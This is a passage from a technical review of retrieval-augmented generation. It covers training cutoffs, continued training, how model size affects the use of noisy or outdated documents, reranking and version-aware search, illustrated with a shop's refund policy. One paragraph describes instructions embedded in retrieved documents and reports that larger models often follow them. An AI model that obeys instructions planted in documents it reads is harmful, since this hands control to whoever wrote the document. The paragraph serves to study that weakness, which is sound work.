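Harder questions can't explain all of the decline, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated cutoff is a year later than GPT-4's. From 2022 to 2023, GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.4 points and Claude's by 5.0. From 2023 to 2024, GPT-4's fell by 4.7 and Claude's by 7.5. Each model's accuracy fell more than the other's in the period when the questions passed its own cutoff, whereas harder questions should have affected both models at the same time.

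This comparison is rough. GPT-4 did not decline on true/false questions from 2022 to 2023, and *LLMLagBench* reports that stated cutoffs can be wrong by months or even years. But *TiEBe* (2025) also found that models' closed-book recall was fairly stable for notable events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, which fits the cutoffs.

A model's training cutoff could cause accuracy to decline on newer events even when the prompt includes the source article and neither reading ability nor difficulty changes. Suppose a model misreads the article 12% of the time. If it remembers the event from training, it may still answer correctly in half of those cases, giving 94% accuracy. If the event happened after its cutoff, it can't rely on memory, so its accuracy is 88%.

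A better experiment would use models that differ only in the year of their training text, like those in *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026). For example, researchers could give the same 2024 articles to a model trained on 2018 text and one trained on 2022 text. Neither model's training text would cover the events, and both would face equally hard questions. If the 2022 model answered more accurately, its newer training text would probably be the reason.

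### Training the model further

Developers can also keep a model the same size and continue training it on new text. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues did this in *TimeLMs* (2022) with a small model trained on tweets up to 2019. Every three months, they trained it on another 4.2 million tweets and saved a copy.

The copy from the first quarter of 2020 had a perplexity 13.7% higher on tweets from the last quarter of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. The perplexity measure was a variant for models that fill in missing words. A model trained once on tweets from the whole period was only about 4% worse on the later tweets than on the earlier ones, so most of the 13.7% probably came from outdated training rather than from the later tweets being harder to predict.

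The updated copies had been trained on more tweets as well as newer ones. To separate the two effects, Loureiro and colleagues trained another copy on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021. They then compared perplexity on tweets from the fourth quarter.

| Last update | Perplexity on fourth-quarter tweets |
|---|---|
| Third quarter | 4.565 |
| Third quarter, with twice as many tweets | 4.534 |
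| Fourth quarter | 4.463 |

The fourth-quarter update reduced perplexity by 0.102 in total. Doubling the third-quarter tweets reduced it by 0.031, so about 30% of the improvement came from more text and 70% from newer text. In practice, a developer would use each copy after the quarter it covers. On the following quarter, the copies were already 1% to 5% worse than on their own.

Lazaridou and colleagues updated their stale model as new articles arrived, which significantly slowed its decline on two of the three collections. Updating only 198,000 of its 287 million parameters worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

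Training a model on newer documents can make it forget older material. Lazaridou and colleagues saw considerable forgetting, but Loureiro and colleagues saw little. The last version of their model predicted tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the version from that quarter did, though two years of tweets may be too short a test. Thomas and colleagues note that mixing in older text can help models retain what they learned, and that the best mixture depends on the subject.

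The benefit of newer training text also depends on the subject. When Thomas and colleagues continued training their models on medical abstracts from a single year, the models trained on the most recent year always predicted the following year's abstracts best. With abstracts from a broader range of sciences, this held in only 12 of 18 comparisons. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight tasks in which continued training recovered only part of the accuracy lost over time.

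### Continued training compared with retrieval

Dai and colleagues recommend continued training to address the decline that remains with retrieval, but did not test it. A direct comparison would give one copy of a model new articles through search, train another copy on the same articles, and then ask both the same later questions, at equal cost.

One result from Lazaridou and colleagues comes fairly close to answering this question. They measured perplexity on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The table shows how well the stale model predicted these words with and without continuous updates to its weights.

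| Occurrence of the new word | Fixed weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| First in the article | 695 | 357 |
| Second, with the first still in the model's input | 76 | 44 |
| Second, with the first no longer in the input | 2,719 | 1,430 |

Updating the weights reduced perplexity on the first occurrence of a new word by 49%. With fixed weights, perplexity was 89% lower on a second occurrence when the first was still in the input. When the weights were also updated, it was 94% lower. For new words, text in the input therefore seems to help more than updating the weights, and the two work well together.

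The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval. The useful text was always in the same article, so there was no risk of a failed search, and copying a repeated word is easier than using a retrieved fact. But the repeated words were not inherently easy to predict, since perplexity was very high when the model could not access the first occurrence.

If the shop changed its refund limit, continued training would take longer than editing the policy page, and the model might still give the old limit if that limit appears more often in its training text. Training seems better suited to gradual changes that no single document explains, such as new slang in customers' messages.

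### Current models that can search

In Daily Oracle, the researchers ran a search for every question. Current models can often decide when to search, so they can also fail by not searching when they need to. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 coding tasks, each of which specified the library version, but the model never used it. They argue that a model searches only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and that it has no reason to suspect one when a familiar function has since changed.

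Describing the required function in the prompt also raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This is limited evidence for retrieval, because the description left out the function's name and any mention of versions. It mostly helped the models work out which function the programmer wanted, not what had changed. Without extended reasoning, adding the version number to the prompt made almost no difference.

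Forecasting tests may understate how much search can help answer questions about the present. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, pages without later information barely improved the forecasts, but no page published before an event can report its outcome. The shop's new refund limit, by contrast, is on the policy page as soon as an employee updates it. The shop can also run a search for every refund request instead of letting the model decide whether to search.

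## Are larger models better at using relevant documents and ignoring irrelevant ones?

Running a search for every refund request helps only if the search finds the right page and the model uses it. Larger models are usually better at using the documents they are given. But they can also answer more questions correctly without documents, so good documents improve fewer of their answers, and bad ones can turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

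### Found, used and spoiled

The effect of retrieval depends on three quantities. F is how often the search finds the evidence for a question that the model can't answer closed-book. U is how often the model then answers correctly. S is the share of the model's correct closed-book answers that retrieval spoils. If a is closed-book accuracy, accuracy with retrieval is roughly

a(1 − S) + (1 − a) · F · U

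The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | a | F | U | S | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 58% | 28 |
| Large | 60% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 80% | 20 |

The large model uses evidence more often and changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but it gains 8 points less from retrieval because it had fewer wrong answers to correct. If a study reported only the gain, people could wrongly conclude that larger models are worse at using retrieved documents.

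### Small models with the answer in front of them

Pandey measured these quantities separately. He asked five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions under four conditions: no retrieval, word-matching search, embedding search and oracle retrieval. The table covers the four smaller models and the 756 questions whose answers appeared in the collection. In each pair, the first figure is for embedding search and the second for oracle retrieval.

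| Parameters | Known closed-book | Unknown questions answered | Known answers spoiled | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 1.3% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | −1.3 / −1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 5% / 10% | 64% / 57% | −1.6 / +4.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6% / 13% | 54% / 46% | −1.9 / +4.9 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8% / 15% | 51% / 42% | −2.9 / +4.2 |

The larger models answered more of the unknown questions and spoiled a smaller share of the known ones. Even so, the net loss from ordinary search grew with size, because the larger models had more correct answers to lose. (The smallest model knew only 11 answers, so its 100% means little.)

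On questions that the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters could already answer without passages, adding the right passage hurt accuracy about as much as adding ordinary search results. This suggests that any added text distracted them. In a pilot with 200 questions, Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped. It got 12.5% right, compared with 12.0% when told to rely on the passages and 19.5% when given none.

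This was a hard test for retrieval. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and embedding search put the answer among its top five passages for only 16% of questions. Pandey also ran the four smaller models compressed. But Llama 3.1 8B, which ran uncompressed, also did worse with every search method, scoring 24% without search and 17.5% with the best method.

### A more realistic search

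Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested 11 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, on 1,500 questions with a collection of 20 million Wikipedia passages. A language model judged the answers, so a correct answer in different words still counted. Each model received between 5 and 100 passages, in three different orders, and Cao and colleagues calculated three measures:

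- The no-degradation rate is how often the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the closed-book answer.
- Retrieval size robustness is how often the answer with a given number of passages is at least as good as the answers with every smaller number.
- Retrieval order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a question's score across the three orders. A question that a model gets right in all three orders scores 1, and one that it gets right in only two scores 0.06.

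All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Accuracy generally rose with model size, but robustness did not. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was more robust than the 70B version. Such differences came mainly from the no-degradation rate.

That rate has a flaw as a measure of how easily documents mislead a model. When answers are simply right or wrong, retrieval can only make things worse on questions that the model already gets right, so

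no-degradation rate = 1 − a · S

By this formula, Pandey's models would score 99%, 94%, 93% and 91% with embedding search, from smallest to largest. The 360-million-parameter model would come first because it had very few correct answers to lose. A model can therefore lose half of its correct answers and still score above 90%, and a larger model's lower score may only reflect its greater knowledge. Cao and colleagues offer the same explanation for their own results.

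Mistral Large answered about 14% of the questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, and it did worse overall with retrieval. Cao and colleagues estimate that Mistral Large and o3-mini would each gain 12 points if retrieval never turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Irrelevant and misleading text

A search can return text that has nothing to do with the question, or text that looks relevant but doesn't help. In the shop, the second kind might be an exchange policy with its own 30-day limit. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added text of each kind to questions from 11 tests. They used a language model to write the second kind. The table gives average scores on the three tests that involve answering questions from documents.

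| Model | No added text | Unrelated document | Lookalike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 77 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 67 | 58 |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 | 58 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66 | 58 | 26 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost ignored the unrelated document but lost 34 points to the lookalikes, more than twice as many as gpt-oss-120b did. Qwen3 30B did only slightly better than Qwen3 4B, perhaps because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Newer models may handle lookalikes better, but the Gemini result shows that high accuracy on clean questions does not guarantee this.

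In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models with recent documents on finance, economics and policy. They counted a response as robust if the model kept an answer it already knew, used the documents when it lacked the answer, or said it didn't know when neither source was enough. With real search results, the share of robust responses rose from 34% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 54% with 70 billion, but stayed between 58% and 60% for Qwen3 models from 4 billion to 32 billion. Even the smallest Qwen3 model tested beat the largest Llama, which suggests that training mattered at least as much as size.

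Larger models can even do worse than smaller ones when documents contain stray instructions. A stored support ticket might include the line "ask the customer to phone us", which the model should treat as part of the record and not as an order. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found that larger models were often worse at ignoring such instructions, by up to 30 points. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that larger models were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy as irrelevant text lengthened the prompt, mainly on questions that required combining several facts.

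### Does the model matter more than the search?

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, compared five models, four search methods and four collections on ten sets of medical questions. They conclude that the model matters much more than the search method or collection. The table shows average accuracy on the three multiple-choice sets.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval, worst to best collection | Average change in points |
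|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% to 72.3% | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3% to 80.9% | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3% to 86.9% | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% to 81.4% | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0% to 84.9% | −1.2 |

On average, retrieval lowered the accuracy of every model, but the drop was only about half as large for the large Llama and Qwen models as for the small ones. Retrieval had little room to help on the exam questions, since most of these models already answered more than 80% correctly.

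These figures only partly support the conclusion about model choice. The largest differences between models come from Mistral 7B, which is weak for its size. Within a family, using a model nine or ten times as large raised closed-book accuracy by 3.6 points for Llama and 2.3 for Qwen. The choice of document collection changed the large Llama's accuracy by 4.6 points. On the seven sets with free-text answers, the closed-book models differed by at most 1.3 points in how closely their wording matched the reference answers. Retrieval from medical abstracts raised the small Llama's score by 1.2 points, enough to match the large Llama without retrieval.

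Nourbakhsh and colleagues also selected 100 research questions for which every search method had found relevant text. They tested the models with this text alone and with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. These are the results for word-matching search.

| Model | Closed-book | Relevant text only | With 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
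| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The large Llama did better than the small one with clean evidence, but neither large model handled unrelated documents better than its smaller counterpart. With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the differences between sizes could be due to chance, but the drop caused by the unrelated documents is too large for that. The possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would get about 33%. Scores below this suggest that the long prompts also caused some other failure, such as unusable answers.

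*MRAG* (2026), another medical study, is more favourable to retrieval. It reports that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The two studies used different questions and document collections, so the effect of model size on this benefit probably depends on both.

### Training models to handle noise

Developers can also train a model on questions paired with imperfect search results. In *Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025), Ding, Tao and colleagues asked whether elaborate versions of this training are still worthwhile for stronger models. Their simplest method paired each question with a random passage from the search results. The more elaborate methods selected passages carefully, or penalised the model for doing much worse with bad passages than with good ones. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on four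 question sets.

| Model | No retrieval training | Random passages | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.0 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

The best method beat random passages by almost 6 points for Llama 2 but by less than 1 point for Llama 3. The advantage was already below 1 point for the older Qwen model, so the evidence for a decline comes mainly from the Llama pair. Those two models are almost the same size, so the comparison is between an older and a newer model rather than a small and a large one.

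In another experiment, they did vary model size, training Qwen2.5 models either on passages that contained the answer or on random search results, then testing them on Natural Questions.

| Parameters | Advantage of answer-containing passages, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +3.1 |
| 1.5 billion | +1.0 |
| 3 billion | +0.7 |
| 7 billion | −0.3 |
| 32 billion | −0.8 |
| 72 billion | −1.1 |

Careful selection helped the small models and slightly hurt the large ones. The pattern may not hold for every model family, since Llama 3 70B did 1.1 points better with passages that contained the answer.

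Even the simplest training raised the three newer models' scores by 8 to 14 points, so these results do not mean that training is unnecessary. Part of the gain probably came from learning to give short answers, which exact-match scoring requires. This would also explain Llama 2's score of 2.2 before training.

The type of training also affects how well a model uses documents. When Lee, Jo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on noisy examples, its average score on the three document tests with lookalikes fell from 27 to 18. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for identifying helpful text raised the average to 30. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two skills separately, giving no answer when the documents are useless and picking out evidence when useful and useless documents are mixed. Their model averaged 66.3 on seven question sets, compared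 with 60.1 for ordinary retrieval and 64.2 for the best earlier training method they tested.

### When the search itself fails

No generator, however large, can use a page that the retriever did not find. Covariate shift can make the retriever miss pages even when the collection is complete and up to date, for example when customers start to word their requests differently.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered questions while keeping their meaning mostly the same. They added unnecessary detail, made the tone more formal, made the wording vaguer, or put typing errors in 10% or 25% of the words. Embedding search handled the extra detail better, while word-matching search handled the typing errors better. Formal wording did the least harm to either kind of search.

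To find the source of each failure, they compared the change in the full system's score on each question with the change in the retriever's score, and with the change in the generator's score when it had the right documents. A correlation near 1 would mean that the two changes were closely related, and a correlation near 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Questions and alteration | Correlation with retriever | Correlation with generator |
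|---|---|---|
| General, errors in 25% of words | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| General, unnecessary detail | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Biomedical, errors in 25% of words | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Biomedical, unnecessary detail | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On general questions, the failures came more from the search than from the generator. On biomedical questions, they came mostly from the generator mishandling extra detail, so a better retriever would have helped little. All the correlations are modest, and the table covers only one retriever paired with one generator.

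A developer can also make the retriever larger. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compares Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and reports that rewording queries generally reduced search quality less for the larger models.

In a new field, the collection may lack the answer. Pandey tried 500 questions about little-known people and things, and no search method found the answer to any of them in the small Wikipedia sample. In *MRAG*, GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of medical research questions correctly with a medical collection and 57.4% with a general one. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that textbooks worked best for exam-style questions and Wikipedia for specialised questions in a conversational style. A combined collection beat each separate one in more than 63% of comparisons.

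A specialised retriever is less certain to help. MedCPT, a retriever trained on searches of medical literature, did not consistently beat word matching in the tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, and it did slightly worse than a general embedding model in *MRAG*. A shop that starts selling medical devices should therefore probably add the right manuals before looking for a new retriever.

### When to skip the search

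If p is the probability that the model already knows the answer, searching raises expected accuracy when (1 − p) · F · U is greater than p · S. That is the same as

p < F · U / (F · U + S)

For Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model with embedding search, F · U is 0.08 and S is 0.51, so it should search only when p is below about 14%. For the large model in the invented example, the threshold is 86% (0.64 ÷ 0.74). A model that is good at using relevant documents and ignoring irrelevant ones should search unless its answer is already very likely to be right, or the search is too slow or expensive.

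If Pandey's model had searched only for questions it could not answer on its own, retrieval would have raised its accuracy by 6.5 points instead of lowering it by 2.9. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Self-RAG as a method that trains a model to request a search when its draft answer is uncertain and then to criticise its own output.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested how well five commercial models decide when to search. Half of the 400 questions were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training, and half were about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Both got 83% of the news questions right with search, compared with 37% and 24% respectively without it. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, but it answered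 38 of those 39 correctly.

Part of this success came from the wording of the questions. About 58% of the news questions included a clue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by taking the share of news questions it searched for and got right, then subtracting the share it handled badly, mostly by not searching. The two best models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. The comparison between products is rough, because the models did not all receive the same instructions and each answered every question only once.

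The test also left out familiar questions whose answers have since changed, such as the shop's refund limit. As Cipollone and colleagues argue, a model has no reason to search for the answers to those questions. In the formula, p should be the probability that the remembered answer is still right, but the model's confidence may not fall when the shop changes its rule.

A model can instead draft an answer from memory and then read the documents before giving a final one. Cao and colleagues found that this consistently improved robustness, though it could limit the best accuracy a model reached with retrieval. After a rule change, the draft would contain the old limit and might bias the final answer towards it. The shop would do better to let the model skip the search for questions such as how many millilitres are in a litre, and to require a search for anything an employee could change.

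## What happens when the collection holds old and new versions of a fact?

When the shop extended its refund limit to 60 days, an employee rewrote the policy page, but the 30-day limit may still appear in a help article, an old PDF or a copy of last year's terms. The shop may not know where all the copies are. It may also need the old terms, for example to deal with a customer who bought something in April.

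### Why search returns both versions

"Customers may return goods within 30 days" and "Customers may return goods within 60 days" differ by one number, so an encoder converts them into nearly identical lists of numbers. A question about the limit is roughly equally close to both. A rewording of the current rule, such as "You have 60 days to send an item back", may be less similar to the policy page than the outdated sentence is.

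Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared statements with stored facts using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.812, while statements that repeated it averaged 0.800. Only 22 of the 98 pairs were contradictions and 32 were duplicates, so this difference could easily be due to chance. But scores in both groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1, which suggests that no similarity threshold can separate contradictions from duplicates. At the best threshold Yadav tried, 5 of the 15 pairs classed as duplicates were something else.

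The right page can even be the one least similar to the question. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The setting was not added until version 2.1. The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 all discuss it, so they ranked highest, and the page for version 2.0 came last of seven.

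### How much harm an outdated passage does

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test of this problem. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences where a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. The test has 96,124 questions and a collection of 219,463 documents that includes both current and earlier versions of the articles.

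They tested models on 10,000 of the questions. Each prompt included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to use the most recent information. The table compares prompts with three passages each. Passages that did not contain an answer were on a related subject. The first figure is the share of right answers and the second is the share of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model responded that it was unsure.

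| Model | Current passage only | Current and outdated | Outdated passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% / 4% | 81% / 14% | 14% / 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% / 5% | 67% / 19% | 12% / 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% / 4% | 54% / 20% | 8% / 69% |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 93% / 4% | 78% / 15% | not tested |

Adding an outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points, even though the current passage was still there and both had dates. On most of the questions they no longer answered correctly, the models gave a wrong answer rather than expressing doubt. Irrelevant passages did far less harm.

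Retrieving only the outdated passage was worse than retrieving nothing. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B got 29% of the questions wrong and responded that it was unsure about 62%, while Qwen2.5 7B got 2% wrong.

As in the test on world leaders, the answer to every question has changed, so these losses are close to a worst case. The outdated passages are also earlier versions of the same articles, whereas outdated text on the web comes from more varied sources, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

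### One page with many past answers

A single up-to-date document can also contain several versions of a fact. A basketball player's Wikipedia page, for example, mentions every team he has played for. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They gave the models either the whole page or its 12 most relevant pieces, each up to 500 characters long.

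They also tried a third method, in which the model extracted facts from the page as entries with a subject, relation, object and date, then answered from the matching entries. They reported results separately for questions each model could and could not answer closed-book. The table combines the two groups. Its whole-page and retrieval results use the version of the page closest to the year in the question.

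| Model | Closed-book | Whole page | Retrieved pieces | Dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 74% | 77% | 85% |

All three models were more accurate with retrieval than with the whole page in the prompt. Using the latest version of the page, which usually contains more history, lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points with retrieval and by 5 to 8 points with the whole page.

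Özer and Yıldız warn that both methods can do worse than answering closed-book, but this happened only on questions the models already answered correctly without help, where the score could only fall. Retrieval from the latest page made 10% of those answers wrong for the 70B model, 18% for Llama 3 8B and 19% for Mistral. It corrected many more of the other answers, so all three models did much better overall with retrieval.

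### Preferring recent documents

The simplest fix is to rank recent documents higher. Ouyang and colleagues tried this by lowering the scores of older documents in a word-matching search engine.

| Search | Current version in top five | Outdated version in top five |
|---|---|---|
| No date weighting | 87% | 88% |
| With date weighting | 70% | 50% |

The weighting removed many outdated documents but also some current ones. A rough calculation suggests it could do more harm than good. For Llama 3.1 70B, an outdated passage lowers the score by about 12 points, so keeping outdated versions out of 39% of searches would gain about 5 points (0.39 × 12). Losing the current passage while the outdated one remains lowers the score by about 67 points, so losing it in 17% of searches would take away about 11 (0.17 × 67). For Llama 3.1 8B, which outdated passages affect more, the gain and the loss are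 both about 9 points. A milder weighting might work better.

The order of the passages in the prompt also matters, but no single order suits every model. With one current, one outdated and one related passage, Llama 3.1 70B got 88% right when the newest came first and 74% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newest last, getting 64% right compared with 41% when it came first. The order made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy.

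A more selective approach is to use a reranker, a second model that reads the retrieved passages and reorders them. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one right passage and 50 wrong ones, each with a date. Of the wrong passages that rerankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated.

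An and colleagues scored the rerankers by mean average precision. With one right passage per question, this is the average of 100 divided by the right passage's rank, so a reranker that always put that passage second would score 50. The best reranker on average, Qwen3-Reranker with 8 billion parameters, scored 66.3 when the question explicitly asked for the latest fact and 58.5 when only the verb tense implied that request.

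They then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the reranker's instruction and kept the versions that worked best. The table shows two of these, along with TempRALM, an earlier method that adds a recency score to the relevance score.

| Method, with the same 8-billion-parameter reranker | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Instruction that did best on changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
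| More balanced instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |

The instruction that did best on changing facts raised the score on them by 17 points and lowered the score on unchanging facts by 1.5. The balanced instruction gained 15 points on changing facts with no measurable loss on unchanging ones. TempRALM improved results on changing facts about as much but lost 21 points on unchanging facts, probably because it favours recent passages even when their date is irrelevant. Increasing the reranker's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the standard instruction raised the score on changing facts by only 9 points.

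The test supplied reliable dates, which a shop may not have. If an employee corrects a spelling mistake on the old help page in July, that page will look newer than the June policy page but still contain the 30-day limit.

### Recording when each fact was valid

A system can record when each fact in a document was true instead of relying on the document's date. In *NUGGETINDEX*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) have a language model split documents into single facts and store each one with a start date, an end date and its sources. If the text gives no start date, the system uses the document's date. If the text gives no end date, the system treats the fact as valid until a later revision drops it or a newer fact from at least two sources replaces it. For each question, the system filters out facts that were not valid at the relevant time, then ranks the rest.

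Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on questions about facts that changed over time.

| System | Relevant facts in top 20 | Share of those valid at the time asked about | Answers with conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| Passages dated within 180 days of that time | 0.2% | 92% | 15% |
| NuggetIndex | 34% | 93% | 7% |

The filter on document dates fails almost completely because an old document can contain a fact that is still true. NuggetIndex avoids this failure, but its recall was 34%, compared with 50% for ordinary passages, even though Zerhoudi and colleagues claim that it loses none. Most of the drop comes from the validity filter, since recall rose to 46% when they switched that off. The final answers also contained slightly fewer of the expected facts, 11.5% compared with 14.3%.

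NuggetIndex also detected an end date for only two thirds of the facts that had one, so some outdated facts remained. On HotpotQA, a test that combines facts from several unchanging documents, it found 79% of the supporting passages in a pooled collection, compared with 86% for ordinary retrieval. Splitting up the text hurt retrieval there, and the system had no outdated facts to remove that could offset the loss.

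Requiring two sources protects the index from a single extraction error, but it could be a problem for the shop, whose new limit might appear on only one page. The shop would probably want its official policy to override every other document immediately.

Roughly, Yadav's system stores a fact such as "refund limit, is, 30 days" and retires it as soon as a newer statement gives the same subject and relation a different value. In four tests of 20 to 30 questions each, with a 7-billion-parameter model that had to answer every question, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time, and Yadav's system did so 0% to 3% of the time. On 50 questions about unchanging facts, Yadav's system was 82% accurate and ordinary retrieval 86%, a difference of two questions.

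The tests were easy for this rule because each pair of statements was identical except for one value. On a messier set of sentences, the system extracted the facts only about 44% of the time. The rule also treats the most recently added statement as the current one, so uploading an old PDF in August could make the system treat the 60-day limit as outdated. Yadav develops the system commercially, so an independent test would be valuable.

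A system can gradually reduce its trust in text as it ages, so that it doesn't have to detect each replacement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives each stored item a period of validity and a trust score that halves every 30 days. In a small test on artificial policy documents, this and other changes to the ranking reduced outdated answers from 35% to 13%. However, any fixed half-life also penalises old text that is still correct.

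### Searching within one version

Software manuals and laws usually have explicit versions. VersionRAG, a system by Stuhlmann and colleagues, labels each piece of text with its document and version. A language model identifies which version a question concerns and restricts the search to it.

VersionRAG also compares successive versions and stores the differences as separate records, which are meant for questions such as "When did the refund limit change?" The May and June pages list different limits but might not mention that the limit changed.

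The main test had 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents.

| Generator | Ordinary RAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 45% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 34% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58% | 84% |

Most of the gain came from the document and version labels. With GPT-5.4 mini, a simple filter on these labels reached 85.5% accuracy without records of changes. Adding the records raised accuracy on questions about unstated changes from 59% to 86%, but made almost no difference on questions about the content of a version. In a second test, on British laws, ordinary RAG answered 21% to 26% of questions correctly, and VersionRAG answered 68% to 75% correctly.

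VersionRAG's main drawback is the work needed to build its index. A language model had to process about 5 million tokens, slightly less text than the whole collection contained. Mistakes in the records of changes remain until someone rebuilds the index. If intermediate versions are missing, the system can only place a change between two versions it has. Stuhlmann and colleagues did not report results on facts that never change, so the test does not show whether the filter worsens answers to ordinary questions.

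The system also cannot yet use a date to work out which version applies. A customer may well say that the blender arrived in May, but is unlikely to mention "version 2 of the refund policy". The shop would have to add a rule for choosing the version, for example by the date of purchase or the date of the request.

### Does a larger generator help?

A larger generator helps when the prompt contains both versions of a fact. In the test by Ouyang and colleagues, the outdated passage lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by about half as many points as it lowered the 8B model's. But when only the outdated passage was present, the larger model answered wrongly slightly more often, 81% of the time compared with 77% for the 8B model. Its greater reading ability could not help because there was no newer passage to compare with the old one.

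The software test supports the same conclusion. With ordinary RAG, GPT-5.4 mini scored 4 points lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, but with VersionRAG it scored 5 points higher. A stronger generator may therefore help most when the search has supplied the right version.

Organising the facts better can also make up for a smaller generator. Llama 3 8B scored 87% with dated facts, the same as Llama 3.1 70B with ordinary retrieval. When Özer and Yıldız asked for complete lists, such as all the teams a player had belonged to, from collections of news articles, the 8B model scored 69% with dated facts and the 70B model 68% with ordinary retrieval. The 70B model scored 76% with dated facts, so size still helped on this harder task.

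This comparison did not use equal amounts of computation, because extracting the facts took extra calls to the model. The two Llama models also came from slightly different releases, and the larger one ran in compressed form. Still, a shop with a few hundred pages could record by hand when each policy applied, which would probably protect it from outdated rules better than switching to a generator nine times the size.

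## Do retrieved past cases help with unfamiliar tasks and changed rules?

In most tests, stored cases help with new tasks that resemble old ones. A dated policy page can give the shop's assistant the right refund limit, but it may not cover a customer who paid partly with a gift card, returned two of three items and lost the receipt. An old ticket from a similar customer might show what to do. A case library can also keep up with rule changes, but only if someone edits it.

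### How an agent learns which case to use

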